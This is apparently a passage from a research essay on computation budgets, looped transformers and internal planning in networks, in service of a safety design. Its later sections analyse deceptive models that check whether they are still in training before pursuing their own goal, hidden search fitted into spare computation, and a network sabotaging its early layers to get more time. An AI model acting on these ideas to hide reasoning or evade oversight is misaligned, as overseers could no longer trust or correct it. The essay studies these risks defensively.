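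Repeating layers takes fewer serial steps than writing out a step for each entry. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth network, sends its state through the same block of layers several times. For the drive problem, Merrill and Sabharwal construct one with a block of eight layers that runs ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, followed by nine more layers. A log of 1,024 entries takes 8 × 10 + 9 = 89 layers, and a log of a million entries takes 169, with the same weights in both cases. Writing a step for each of the 1,024 entries would take 1,024 consecutive full forward passes.

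In this construction, hand-written code outside the network sets the number of loops by counting the input's entries, taking the logarithm and rounding up. For written steps, the code could use budget forcing with both limits proportional to the input length. The added depth therefore does not require learned halting.

The programmer needs a formula for the depth that each question requires. Some problems have one. For example, ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops are always enough to find out whether two computers in a network of n machines are connected, because each loop can double the length of the paths that the transformer has checked. No such formula exists for arbitrary questions in natural language, so the operator would have to set a generous number of loops for every question. This would waste computation on easy questions. It could also make the answers worse, because trained networks do not always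 work well with more loops than they had in training.

### More loops than in training

In 2023, learned halting looked like a good way to choose the number of loops for unfamiliar problems. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, added the halting mechanism of Adaptive Computation Time to image networks. They trained the networks to judge whether two dots lie on the same curve, using curves of 9 to 18 segments, and to solve mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares. Their best network was 86 percent accurate on curves of 24 segments, where guessing gives 50 percent. It solved 87 percent of 19-by-19 mazes and 50 percent of 25-by-25 mazes. It used four to six steps on the shortest curves and up to nine on the longest. Training allowed 12 steps, so the curve task tested how the network chose a number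 of steps within that limit more than whether it could exceed it.

Veerabadran and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule that stops the computation when the network's state has almost stopped changing. The rule did no better than chance on the curves, but with it the network solved 50 percent of the 19-by-19 mazes, compared with 16 percent when the same network ran for the number of steps used in training. The learned rule scored higher still, but on different networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from learning when to stop.

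Looped language models have gained little from running more loops than they were trained with. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the Ouro models, trained with at most four loops, performed worse with five to eight, by an amount that varied with the task. In *ARLoop* (2026), models of two sizes were trained with four loops, and neither predicted text better with more. In *dLoop* (2026), a model trained with up to three extra loops scored about the same on grade-school mathematics with four extra loops (78.1 percent) and five (78.4 percent) as with three.

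*UpLoop* (2026) makes it possible to separate the benefit of an extra loop from the effect of not having trained the model with it. The table gives percent accuracy for two models, one trained with up to three loops and one with up to four.

| Benchmark | Trained for 3, run for 3 | Trained for 3, run for 4 | Trained for 4, run for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 36.6 | 34.7 | 39.5 |
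| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 36.1 | 34.0 | 39.3 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 85.6 | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 68.3 | 72.0 | 73.8 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 60.3 | 64.8 | 64.3 |

On the hardest mathematics problems, a fourth loop raises scores by about three points if the model has been trained for it and lowers them by about two if it hasn't. On programming problems, most or all of the benefit appears without the extra training.

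Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* how additional loops can first improve a model's results and then worsen them. They trained a simplified looped transformer to determine which points in a graph are connected. Trained with three loops on chains of four points, the model was exactly right about chains of 16 points when run for six loops, but not when run for fewer or more.

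Each loop triples the distance over which information travels along the graph. But three loops leave a small error during training, and the network learns to compensate by blending a little of a uniform average into its state, as if every point were connected to every other. Further loops compound this blending. After t loops, the part of the state that depends on the graph has the weight:

γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2)

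Here γ is a learned number slightly below 1. If the weight is 99 percent after three loops, it falls to 75 percent after six, 43 percent after seven and 8 percent after eight. Eventually the network classifies unconnected points as connected. Yang and colleagues also prove that a number of loops chosen only from the training data can be safe for considerably harder graphs, so an operator can set the number in advance without a trained stopping rule.

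A small change in architecture can greatly extend the number of steps over which a looped transformer stays accurate. In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) trained looped transformers on Rule 30, a procedure that computes each row of black and white cells from the previous row and behaves chaotically. Code set the number of loops to the number of rows, which was at most 12 in training. In the plain version, accuracy collapsed between rows 18 and 31. With the state carried from one loop to the next multiplied by 0.9, more than 99 percent of the results at row 60 were correct in all 64 cells. All 30 training runs, across six designs with some such decay, still worked at row 60, and 29 got more than half of the results exactly right at row 1,000. The decay halves small errors within six loops, compared with at least 32 without it.

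Training can also fail to find a solution that the network can represent. Binary addition is in TC0, so fixed depth is no obstacle in principle. But in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), ordinary transformers became much less accurate on numbers longer than those in training. The best looped networks stayed accurate on much longer numbers, using either 20 loops or as many loops as the input length, but other training runs of the same networks failed soon after the trained lengths. The proposed remedy is a stopping rule trained by reinforcement learning. Learned halting might therefore make training more reliable even if it doesn't expand what the network can compute.

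Low accuracy does not always mean that a network lacks depth. Baek and colleagues found that the Tiny Recursive Model solved 83.6 percent of difficult Sudokus with its usual 16 rounds and 92.1 percent with 320. Their own model, which adds random variation to each round, solved 96.1 percent with about as much computation as the 320-round run, divided among 20 parallel samples of 16 rounds each. It took 0.18 seconds per puzzle, compared with 2.8 for the 320-round run. In this test, raising the number of samples, which is set in code, used the budget better than adding rounds.

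### Uncertainty when depth runs out

A predictor that cannot follow the whole log can still give a useful answer. If it cannot tell which of the five slots holds the backup, a calibrated probability for slot 3 is 20 percent. The company blocks any action with more than a 1 percent risk, so it blocks the wipe and the drive is safe. The uncertainty is computational in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because the log contains the answer. The drawback is that the company also blocks harmless wipes, which make up four out of five of the wipes blocked in this example.

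Ordinary training encourages such an answer on logs like those in the training data. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a network that can only guess has an average loss of ln 5, or about 1.61, if it gives each slot 20 percent, and 2.97 if it gives one slot 90 percent and the others 2.5 percent each. Recognising that a log is too long is also much easier than following it, because counting entries takes very little depth. But training on short logs does not penalise confident errors on long ones, and a network that puts the backup in slot 1 with 99.5 percent confidence would let the agent wipe slot 3.

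There is little evidence on whether networks report uncertainty in this situation. The experiments with additional loops measured accuracy or average prediction error, not whether confidence fell as the networks ran out of depth. The closest evidence comes from Baek and colleagues, who tested models on puzzles with several valid solutions. In a puzzle that requires placing queens on a 10-by-10 board so that none attack each other, earlier recursive models always returned the same answer to a given puzzle and found at most 6 percent of the valid solutions. The randomised model found 58 percent in 20 samples. Its samples reflect some of the ambiguity, but Baek and colleagues did not check whether the sample frequencies match the correct probabilities, and they list uncertainty calibration among the safeguards that high-stakes uses would require.

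The halting heads in such models suggest a partial solution. Code could fix the number of loops, while a head estimates whether the current answer is correct and that estimate is shown to the operator. The estimates would need testing on problems that require more depth than those in training. This would be easy for the drives, because a short program can generate logs of any length along with the correct answers.

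## Whether a fixed budget moves control into the forward pass

Code can fix the number of layers, loops and samples, but it does not determine what the network computes in them. When the guardrail judges the proposal to delete the backup, its prompt may mention failed copies, old invoices, access rights and many other things that could affect the answer, and the trained weights determine which of these the layers work on. An operator who fixes the budget to keep decisions about computation out of the network may only have moved them into the forward pass, where nobody can inspect them.

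This worry rests on what one might call the displacement argument:

1. A network with a fixed budget cannot pursue every line of computation that would improve its answer.
2. Training rewards the network for spending its budget on the lines that matter for the input.
3. Attention and gating, which weight information by numbers computed from the input, allow the network to do this.
4. Training therefore produces an internal policy for allocating computation.
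5. Such a policy is metalevel control.

If all five statements are true, an external budget fixes only the total amount of computation, and the metalevel control that designers wanted to avoid still happens inside every forward pass. The last step is the weakest, because a network can select information without estimating the value of any computation.

### Scarcity, training and attention

Whether a fixed budget is scarce depends on the question. No forward pass can work through every combination of thirty unmentioned facts, but a network that only has to tell cats from dogs may have more layers than it needs. Space for intermediate results is also limited, because each layer passes on a fixed-length list of numbers for every token, and different lines of computation have to share that list.

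Training rewards good allocation only through the prediction loss, and a useless computation raises that loss only if it displaces a useful one. Suppose a group of layers has room to work out either the consequences of a failed copy or the age of an invoice. On questions about backups, working out the consequences of the failed copy lowers the loss by 0.30, and working out the age of the invoice lowers it by 0.02. Weights that direct the layers to the copy therefore reduce the loss by an extra 0.28, so training favours them. If the layers had room for both computations, choosing between them would not lower the loss further. Training therefore rewards selection when the budget is scarce, although it may still fail to find weights that select well.

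Attention gives the network a means of selection. An attention head computes a score for every token it can read and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i and wᵢ is the share it contributes to the head's output. If one of ten tokens has a score of 3 and the others have 0, that token contributes 69 percent. If all ten scores are equal, each token contributes 10 percent. The head does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, but the later layers receive different information. A gate similarly multiplies a result by a number, usually between 0 and 1.

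### The objection that every unit runs anyway

In a feedforward network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and every unit runs on every input. A gate that outputs 0 discards a result the network has already computed. No computation ends early or receives more time, so a critic of the displacement argument can say that a controller would have nothing to control inside the pass. The main exceptions are designs with routers, such as mixture-of-experts networks, which leave some parameters unused.

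The critic is right that a forward pass of fixed depth cannot control when it stops. But metalevel control also includes selecting which computation to do next. A layer that combines facts may run on every input while earlier attention determines which facts it combines. For example, sixteen facts form 120 pairs, so if the layer has room for four pairs, selecting its input amounts to selecting four of 120 possible computations.

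A network can also compute several candidates in parallel and discard all but one, in which case it selects after it has used the budget on all of them. The displacement argument depends on cases where the network selects before it computes, since only those involve allocating the budget. A change in the output does not show whether selection came before or after the computation, so researchers have to examine the order of events inside the network.

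### Three grades of internal selection

Even selection before the computation may fall short of metalevel control. The final premise merges three things that a network can do:

- **Input-dependent processing:** the internal results vary with the input.
- **Selection by a learned score:** the network computes a score for each alternative, and the scores determine what later parts of the network work on.
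- **Selection by estimated value:** the scores estimate how much a computation would improve the answer, compared with what else the network could compute.

Only selection by estimated value matches the definition of metalevel control. The table applies the distinctions to four cases.

| Network | Input-dependent processing | Selection by a learned score | Selection by estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
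| Image classifier with fixed filters | Yes | No | No |
| Attention in a language model | Yes | Yes, of the tokens that a head reads | Possible, but nothing in the design requires it |
| Mixture-of-experts router | Yes | Yes, of the experts that process a token | Possible, but the score may only reflect which expert usually suits such a token |
| Network that searches over chess moves | Yes | Yes, if it examines some lines further than others | Only if it estimates what examining a line would add |

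In the chess case, the value of a move differs from the value of analysing it further. As with the guardrail's samples, more analysis is worth most where it could reverse the choice, so there is little value in analysing a move that is already clearly better than the alternative. A network could also evaluate all the legal moves in parallel and return the best one, which would be a search without any choice of which computations to run.

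A learned score can differ from an estimate of value when the context changes. Suppose an attention head gives high scores to the words "second copy failed" because such words usually matter. An engineer then adds to the prompt that the backup is empty, so deleting it cannot destroy any data. Working out the consequences of the failed copy now has no value, but a score that depends only on the words stays high when an estimate of value should fall.

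### Look-ahead in a chess network

The clearest evidence of planning in a single forward pass comes from chess. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with hand-written search code. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It proposes a move after one pass through 15 layers. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

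The network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its decision to move the knight to g6 should depend on what it stores about h4.

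They tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position that changes its preferred move. Then they copied the internal numbers for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. Copying the numbers for the square of White's second move at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged only 0.55.

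One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. Setting the single attention weight that links these squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, although the network has about 1.5 million such weights. A probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's internal numbers, identified White's second move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe was 15 percent accurate on a network with random weights.

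Another experiment addresses the objection that every unit runs anyway. It suggests that the position determines which computation matters for the answer, even though the amount of computation is constant. Of the network's 360 attention heads, 78 follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and all of them run on every position. For puzzles with a longer solution, the researchers blocked information leaving the square of White's second move, but only in the heads for the piece that moves there. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

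These results show look-ahead and selection by a learned score, but not selection by estimated value. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, and the effects were weaker when Black's reply went to a different square from White's first move. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves. An allocator would then have sequences to choose between, but the network might process them all in parallel.

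Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but something else overrides it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. An operator who found a planning mechanism in a network would still not know how much it influences the answer.

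Leela's developers trained this version of the network by supervised learning, on data that an earlier model had produced using search. The network never received a reward for winning a game. Training on prediction alone can thus produce look-ahead if the data come from a process that looks ahead. This matters for the Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to model the planning of other agents. A Predictor that forecasts a chess player's next move well would probably need some look-ahead, even if it had no preference about who wins.

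### A Sokoban agent that walks in circles

Reinforcement learning can reward extra computation directly. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a small recurrent network on levels with four boxes. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, so every move gets nine layers of computation. Its internal state carries over from one move to the next.

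A probe can read a plan from this state by predicting the direction in which each box will move. It predicts at least 90 percent of box movements 50 steps before they occur. Taufeeque and colleagues also altered the internal state to change the plan, and the box then moved in the new direction in 49 percent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end. Thomas Bush and colleagues found similar evidence at about the same time, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Bush's team altered plans on 200 simple handmade levels, whereas their own tests, with 24,000 data points, used hard levels from a standard collection.

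The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. A circle of four steps gives it 36 more layers of computation before the next push, but lowers its score by 0.4 points, at 0.1 per step. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so the circle raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. The threshold is lower if one counts the penalties that accumulate after a failure.

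Several experiments support this explanation:

- **Timing:** Most circles start within the first five steps of a level, when an early mistake can ruin everything.
- **Quality of the plan:** At the start of a circle, the plan's accuracy score is 51 percent, compared with 68 percent at the same point in other episodes. It then improves by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside circles.
- **Forced waiting:** Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removes about three quarters of the early circles.
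- **A cheaper way to wait:** If engineers add a "do nothing" move with a smaller penalty and retrain the agent, it replaces many of the circles with that move, while the total number of wasted steps stays about the same.

The agent therefore gets more computation when its plan is poor, as it would under a metalevel controller. Although the budget for each move is fixed, the number of moves can vary. A language model with a fixed number of layers can likewise get more computation when it controls how many reasoning tokens it writes.

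It is less clear whether the network estimates the value of computing. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an internal estimate of how good each plan is and found none. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. It might instead have learned a simple habit of walking in circles when certain parts of the plan are missing, which would be enough to earn the extra points.

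The Scientist AI's Predictor lacks most of what makes the habit possible. It keeps no memory between queries, and consequence-invariant training doesn't reward it for what happens afterwards. The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues also includes "No persistent internal or external recurrence" among its measures against emerging agency. The Sokoban result is a warning about agents whose per-step budget looks fixed, but it provides little evidence about a stateless predictor that runs once and stops.

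### Layer use in language models

If language models allocate their layers internally, harder questions might make more use of the later ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose training consists largely of predicting the next token. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. From these effects they calculated a depth score:

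d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here l is the layer number and eₗ is that layer's measured importance. In a network of four layers with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the importances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3.

The score stayed about the same as difficulty increased, both across competition problems in the MATH dataset and across questions that required combining more facts. The layers in the second half of the models also had almost no effect on the computation for later tokens and mostly refined the probabilities for the current one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models process everything "with a fixed circuit on a fixed computation budget".

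This is evidence against an internal policy that gives hard questions a longer chain of computation. It does not rule out a policy that selects different computations at the same depth, because the score measures only where in the network computation happens. The sample was also small, with 20 questions per difficulty level.

A more controlled experiment in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gave a different result. It used short stories about families. In a story where John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model has to infer that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Longer stories require up to ten such links. Since the answer is always a single token, all the relevant computation happens within one forward pass. The researchers converted each layer's internal numbers into a prediction to see where the right answer first appeared.

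In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers appeared several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues suggest that earlier tests missed such effects because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on the stories. After training that adjusted all their parameters, the models used more layers to combine information from longer stories, and more layers for parents and uncles than for brothers and sisters. Adding a sibling to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, so this is roughly how an allocator should divide a fixed budget. But a model can do this by learning a low score for the word "brother", which seldom matters. Nobody has shown that the models estimate what a particular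 link contributes to a particular story.

The fully retrained models, however, lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When training adjusted only the attention layers, the models kept their general language ability and still handled longer stories, but the right answer appeared at about the same layer for short and long stories. A general language model may need many of its layers for other tasks, which leaves less room to vary their use. Csordás and colleagues also found that small models they trained from scratch on mathematics processed harder steps more deeply. A predictor trained on a narrow range of questions may therefore learn to allocate computation internally to a greater extent than today's general models do.

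### Opaque serial depth as a limit

Even if some selection happens inside the network, fixed depth arguably limits it. Each choice that depends on an earlier result needs at least one more serial step. If estimating, choosing and computing together took four layers, an 80-layer network could make at most 20 such choices in a row.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this limit measurable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that a system can perform without passing through something people can interpret, such as written text. The paper counts simple operations instead of layers because what counts as a layer is often unclear. For Google's Gemma 3 models, its upper bounds on this depth range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

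Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for ordinary transformers:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the network's width and S is the number of tokens in the context. A network with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. The table shows how other designs would change this figure.

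| Design | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| One forward pass | 6,880 |
| Written reasoning of any length, if the text counts as interpretable | 6,880 |
| The same layers looped ten times | 68,800 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps that pass on internal numbers instead of text | 6,880,000 |
| A lasting memory of internal numbers that the network can read and rewrite | No limit per query |

A learned stopping rule does not necessarily weaken the limit, because code outside the network can still set a maximum. If that code allows at most ten loops, the depth cannot exceed 68,800, whether the network always runs all ten or a halting head ends some computations early.

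The limit seems fairly stable for current models. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who puts the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that reason without text could quickly change that.

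The measure depends on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma is a text model that revises many tokens together over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates a depth of 23,571 if people can interpret the information passed between steps, and 608,016 if they cannot. The comparable ordinary Gemma model has a depth of 21,235. Sheffield and colleagues count text as a break in the chain if the model learned to produce it from human-readable data, even if later training makes the text hard to understand. Their measure can therefore be low for a model whose written reasoning is useless to a human reader.

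Even a reliable figure limits only the number of successive steps, not how many lines a network examines in parallel or how far ahead they reach. A looped transformer, for example, can double the length of the paths it checks with every loop. Harder kinds of planning probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to problems in which chance affects the result of each action. If widely believed conjectures are true, low-depth circuits cannot solve these problems in general. But a network may plan well enough in common cases without solving the general problem, as Leela does in 15 layers. Fixed depth rules out very long hidden deliberation, but nobody knows how much depth a harmful internal controller would need.

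### What would count as an internal allocator

Researchers would have found an internal allocator if they could read an estimate of a computation's worth from the network, and if changing that estimate changed what the network computed next. Taufeeque and colleagues use similar conditions for plans, requiring that a simple probe can predict the future actions and that changing the internal state changes those actions accordingly.

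Researchers could use the family stories to test for an allocator. They could first measure how much each link matters by blocking the computation that combines it with the others and recording how much the loss rises. Suppose blocking the link to an uncle raises the loss by 0.40 and blocking the link to a brother raises it by 0.05. A probe on an earlier layer, before the network combines the links, would then have to predict these increases for new stories. The prediction should also drop when a sentence in the story already gives the answer, since the link is then no longer worth working out, whereas a score that depends only on the word "uncle" would stay the same.

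To test causality, researchers could use the method with which Taufeeque and colleagues altered the Sokoban plans. It makes the smallest change to the internal numbers that raises the probe's reading to a chosen level:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of internal numbers, p is the probe's list of weights, and α is the new reading. If raising the estimate for the brother makes later layers do more computation on that link and less on the uncle, the estimate controls computation. If only the final answer changes, the probe may have found only evidence for one answer over another.

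A failed search would not prove that a network has no allocator, because the allocator's estimates might be spread over many layers in a form that a simple probe cannot read. The Sokoban network is probably the best place to start, since its behaviour already resembles metalevel control. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict when the agent will walk in circles, but their main causal tests cover only the probes for box and agent movements and for the next box and target. Researchers could raise or lower the circling probe's reading and see whether the agent starts or stops walking in circles.

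## Whether scarce computation discourages hidden search

A network that selects its own computations could in principle use some of them for something other than the answer. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that a constant shortage of computation discourages this, because any extra task, such as devising a complex plan to take over, would make the network's predictions less precise somewhere else. If they are right, a tight computation budget makes a predictor safer as well as cheaper to run.

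### The budget-pressure argument

Bengio and colleagues make this argument about the theories that the Scientist AI averages over. One of these theories might explain the data while also encoding a hidden agenda, but it would incur two penalties. Encoding the agenda takes extra instructions, and ten extra bits reduce the theory's prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The theory's predictions also take more work to compute, so a network with limited computation approximates them badly and the theory seems to fit the data less well. Theories without a hidden agenda can lose weight this way too. For large molecules, the network gives more weight to the approximations of chemistry than to the equations of quantum physics, because it cannot work out what the equations predict.

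The same reasoning applies to plans that the network itself might compute, but only under three conditions. The budget has to be tight enough that more computation would improve the predictions. The plan has to use the same layers, or the same space for intermediate results, as the prediction. And the loss of accuracy has to occur on the training data, because training cannot correct an error that never appears there. Scarce computation would therefore not discourage a hidden plan that ran in parallel on units the prediction doesn't need, or that ran only in situations the training data don't contain.

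*Scheming AIs* (2023), an analysis of AI systems that might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, distinguishes two ways extra reasoning could count against such a system. The reasoning could lower its reward, or training could favour faster networks even when the reward is the same. Bengio and colleagues rely on the first, with accuracy in place of reward. Their computation budget also includes network size and training length, so an operator who limits the steps per question controls only part of it.

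### Search in training or at run time

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. An optimiser, in their sense, searches possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A network can play tic-tac-toe perfectly without such a search by following a few simple rules, but chess has too many positions for rules of that kind.

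Training can therefore either find good heuristics in advance or find a search procedure that works out an answer to each question at run time. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a simple model with N kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. A search that contributes x bits at run time takes f(x) bits to learn. Training spreads the remaining bits over all N situations, so the total for each situation is:

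(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x², a cost invented for illustration. With two kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, and search supplies 1 of the 50.5 bits while heuristics supply the rest. With ten kinds, the best choice is x = 5, and search supplies 5 of the 12.5 bits.

A limit on running time caps x. If the cap is 2 bits, search supplies only 2 of 11.6 bits with ten kinds of situation, but 2 of about 2.1 bits with 1,000 kinds, because heuristics then supply only 0.1. In this model, a tight budget makes search weaker, but training on sufficiently varied questions still favours as much search as the budget allows, and a general predictor faces very varied questions.

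Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make learned optimisers less likely, since training would then do more of the work in advance. A preference for short descriptions has the opposite effect. In a maze with 2,000 forks, a list of the right turns takes 2,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze might take 500. If the preference for short descriptions is strong enough, training may find the general program even if it uses only one maze. That program takes more steps at run time than reading the list would.

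Limited time could also make the learned optimisers that still arise more likely to have the wrong objective. Pursuing a simple stand-in for the training objective is quicker than working out each time what that objective requires, and the stand-in may lead to different behaviour outside training. Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty "a double-edged sword" because it may have this effect while also making learned optimisers rarer.

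Designers can also write the search themselves. If code already explores the possible moves in a game, the network gains less by learning to explore them internally. Code that draws and averages samples might similarly reduce the benefit of internal search in the Scientist AI. But Leela Chess Zero has hand-written search too, and its network still learned to look ahead, perhaps because reproducing the results of a search in one pass lowered its loss. Training a Predictor's fast answers to match the averages from its slow mode would create a similar incentive.

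### Speed against simplicity

In later online posts, Evan Hubinger and others discussed speed priors, which are tendencies in training to favour programs that use less computation. Their main concern was deception, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue a different objective later. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) sets out the basic case for speed priors, which is that a deceptive model has to work out how to do the task, as an honest one does, and also has to deduce that doing the task serves its own objective.

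*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three programs:

- **Honest:** it stores a description of what the task rewards and acts on it.
- **Fast deceptive:** it stores the same description, but first checks whether it is still in training, for example by looking for the factors of a number that nobody is known to have factored.
- **Simple deceptive:** it stores only a simple objective of its own, and works out on every question that it has to pass training and what passing requires.

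The check makes the fast deceptive program slightly slower and slightly more complex than the honest one, so it loses on both counts, though only barely. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower. Suppose it saves 300 bits by leaving out the description, and takes 1,000 extra steps to work out the same information. If training treats one step as equivalent to λ bits, it favours the honest program when:

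1,000 λ > 300

In this invented case, a step has to count for more than 0.3 bits. The post leaves the actual exchange rate open, but suggests that researchers could study it in models similar to today's by comparing the resources needed to store a fact with those needed to derive it again.

Hubinger doubts that a suitable balance between speed and simplicity is easy to find. A strong enough speed prior favours a lookup table that memorises the training data, so simplicity needs some weight too, but that may favour the simple deceptive program. Memory also weakens the argument, because a model can derive its strategy once and save it, but the Predictor is stateless and so avoids this problem.

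A preference for speed can also make a program less reliable on unfamiliar cases. Hubinger gives the example of predicting how spheres bounce in a box. With 100 spheres, a program that checks every pair for collisions examines 4,950 pairs. If spheres hit only near neighbours during training, a program that checks six neighbours for each sphere examines 300 pairs and is just as accurate. The faster program fails once the spheres mix. A guardrail trained on a tight budget might similarly skip a check that rarely mattered in its training data.

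Even a strong speed prior might not apply to the program that produces the answer. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that, for a very varied set of problems, the fastest solution may be to search for a suitable smaller program each time. The fastest search returns a program that is easy to find, which is probably simple but not necessarily fast. A commenter objected that the fastest solution would have the right behaviour built in, since searching takes extra computation. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. With enough different functions, following the slope downhill is probably faster than looking up each answer in a huge table.

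These arguments are mostly informal. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of the debate, warns that many of them lack substantial proofs and that results about abstract computers may not carry over to neural networks. The Sokoban agent provides some evidence from a trained network, since it walked in circles despite the penalty on every step. A time penalty evidently does not remove search that gains more reward than the penalty takes away. It might still remove search that contributes nothing to the task, the kind that concerns Bengio and colleagues.

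### Slack on easy questions

A uniform budget that is tight on hard questions can far exceed what easy ones need. Suppose an operator sets a budget of 64 steps because the hardest tenth of questions need that many, while the rest need only 8. Each of those easier questions then has 56 spare steps. A hidden search of 40 steps would fit within those steps without making any answer less accurate, so the pressure that Bengio and colleagues describe would be absent on those questions.

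Paul Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, objected that a speed prior limiting only the maximum computation does not penalize a program that misbehaves only on tasks needing less than the maximum. A penalty on average computation would count against such a program. In the example, honest answers take 13.6 steps on average, and a 40-step search on the easy questions raises the average to 49.6. If each step adds 0.001 to the loss, the hidden search adds 0.036, although accuracy is unchanged.

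*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes increasing the budget gradually during training and stopping as soon as the network performs well. This avoids giving the network more steps than the hardest questions need. It does not solve the problem, though, because every question still receives the same number of steps, and the network can use them all even on easier questions.

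A stopping rule that ended easy questions after 8 steps would remove the slack, so the scarcity argument seems to support adaptive budgets at least as well as fixed ones. This inference goes beyond what Bengio and colleagues claim. It does not favour learned allocation in particular, because a programmer could write the stopping rule by hand, or the operator could sort questions into groups with budgets of 8 and 64 steps.

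The stopping rule would have to apply during training, because that is when the loss can penalize a hidden search. It would also need to stop computation promptly. A halting head that estimates only whether the answer is correct fails to do this on questions the model cannot solve. A hand-written rule that waits until the network's state stops changing would let a hidden search prolong its own computation, because the search would keep changing the state.

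Colognese suggests training a separate model to predict how many runs each task needs, or attaching outputs to earlier layers and rewarding the network for answering from them. He warns that an already deceptive network could sabotage its early layers to get more time. He therefore recommends training the separate model offline, where the network cannot influence it. With a fixed budget, the network could not gain time this way.

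A generous fixed number of samples can leave much less room for hidden search than a generous fixed number of loops, because spare samples add no serial depth unless the text passed from one sample to the next contains a plan to continue.

Researchers could test whether spare computation matters by training a network on a main task and an unrelated side task, then removing the reward for the side task. A probe could measure how quickly the side-task computation fades. If scarcity suppresses useless computation, the side-task computation should fade faster when easy questions end after 8 steps than when every question runs for 64.

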